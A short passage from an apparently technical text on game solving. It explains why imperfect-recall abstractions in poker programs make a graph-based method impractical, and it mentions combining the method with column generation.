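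This rules out the abstractions that made imperfect recall popular in poker. In the 2009 hold'em program that forgot its groups after every round, a player on the river could have been in any of 169 + 64 + 512 earlier groups, so k is roughly 750, and 3⁷⁵⁰ has more than 350 digits. Carminati and colleagues suggest combining the graph with column generation, so that a program builds only the parts it needs.
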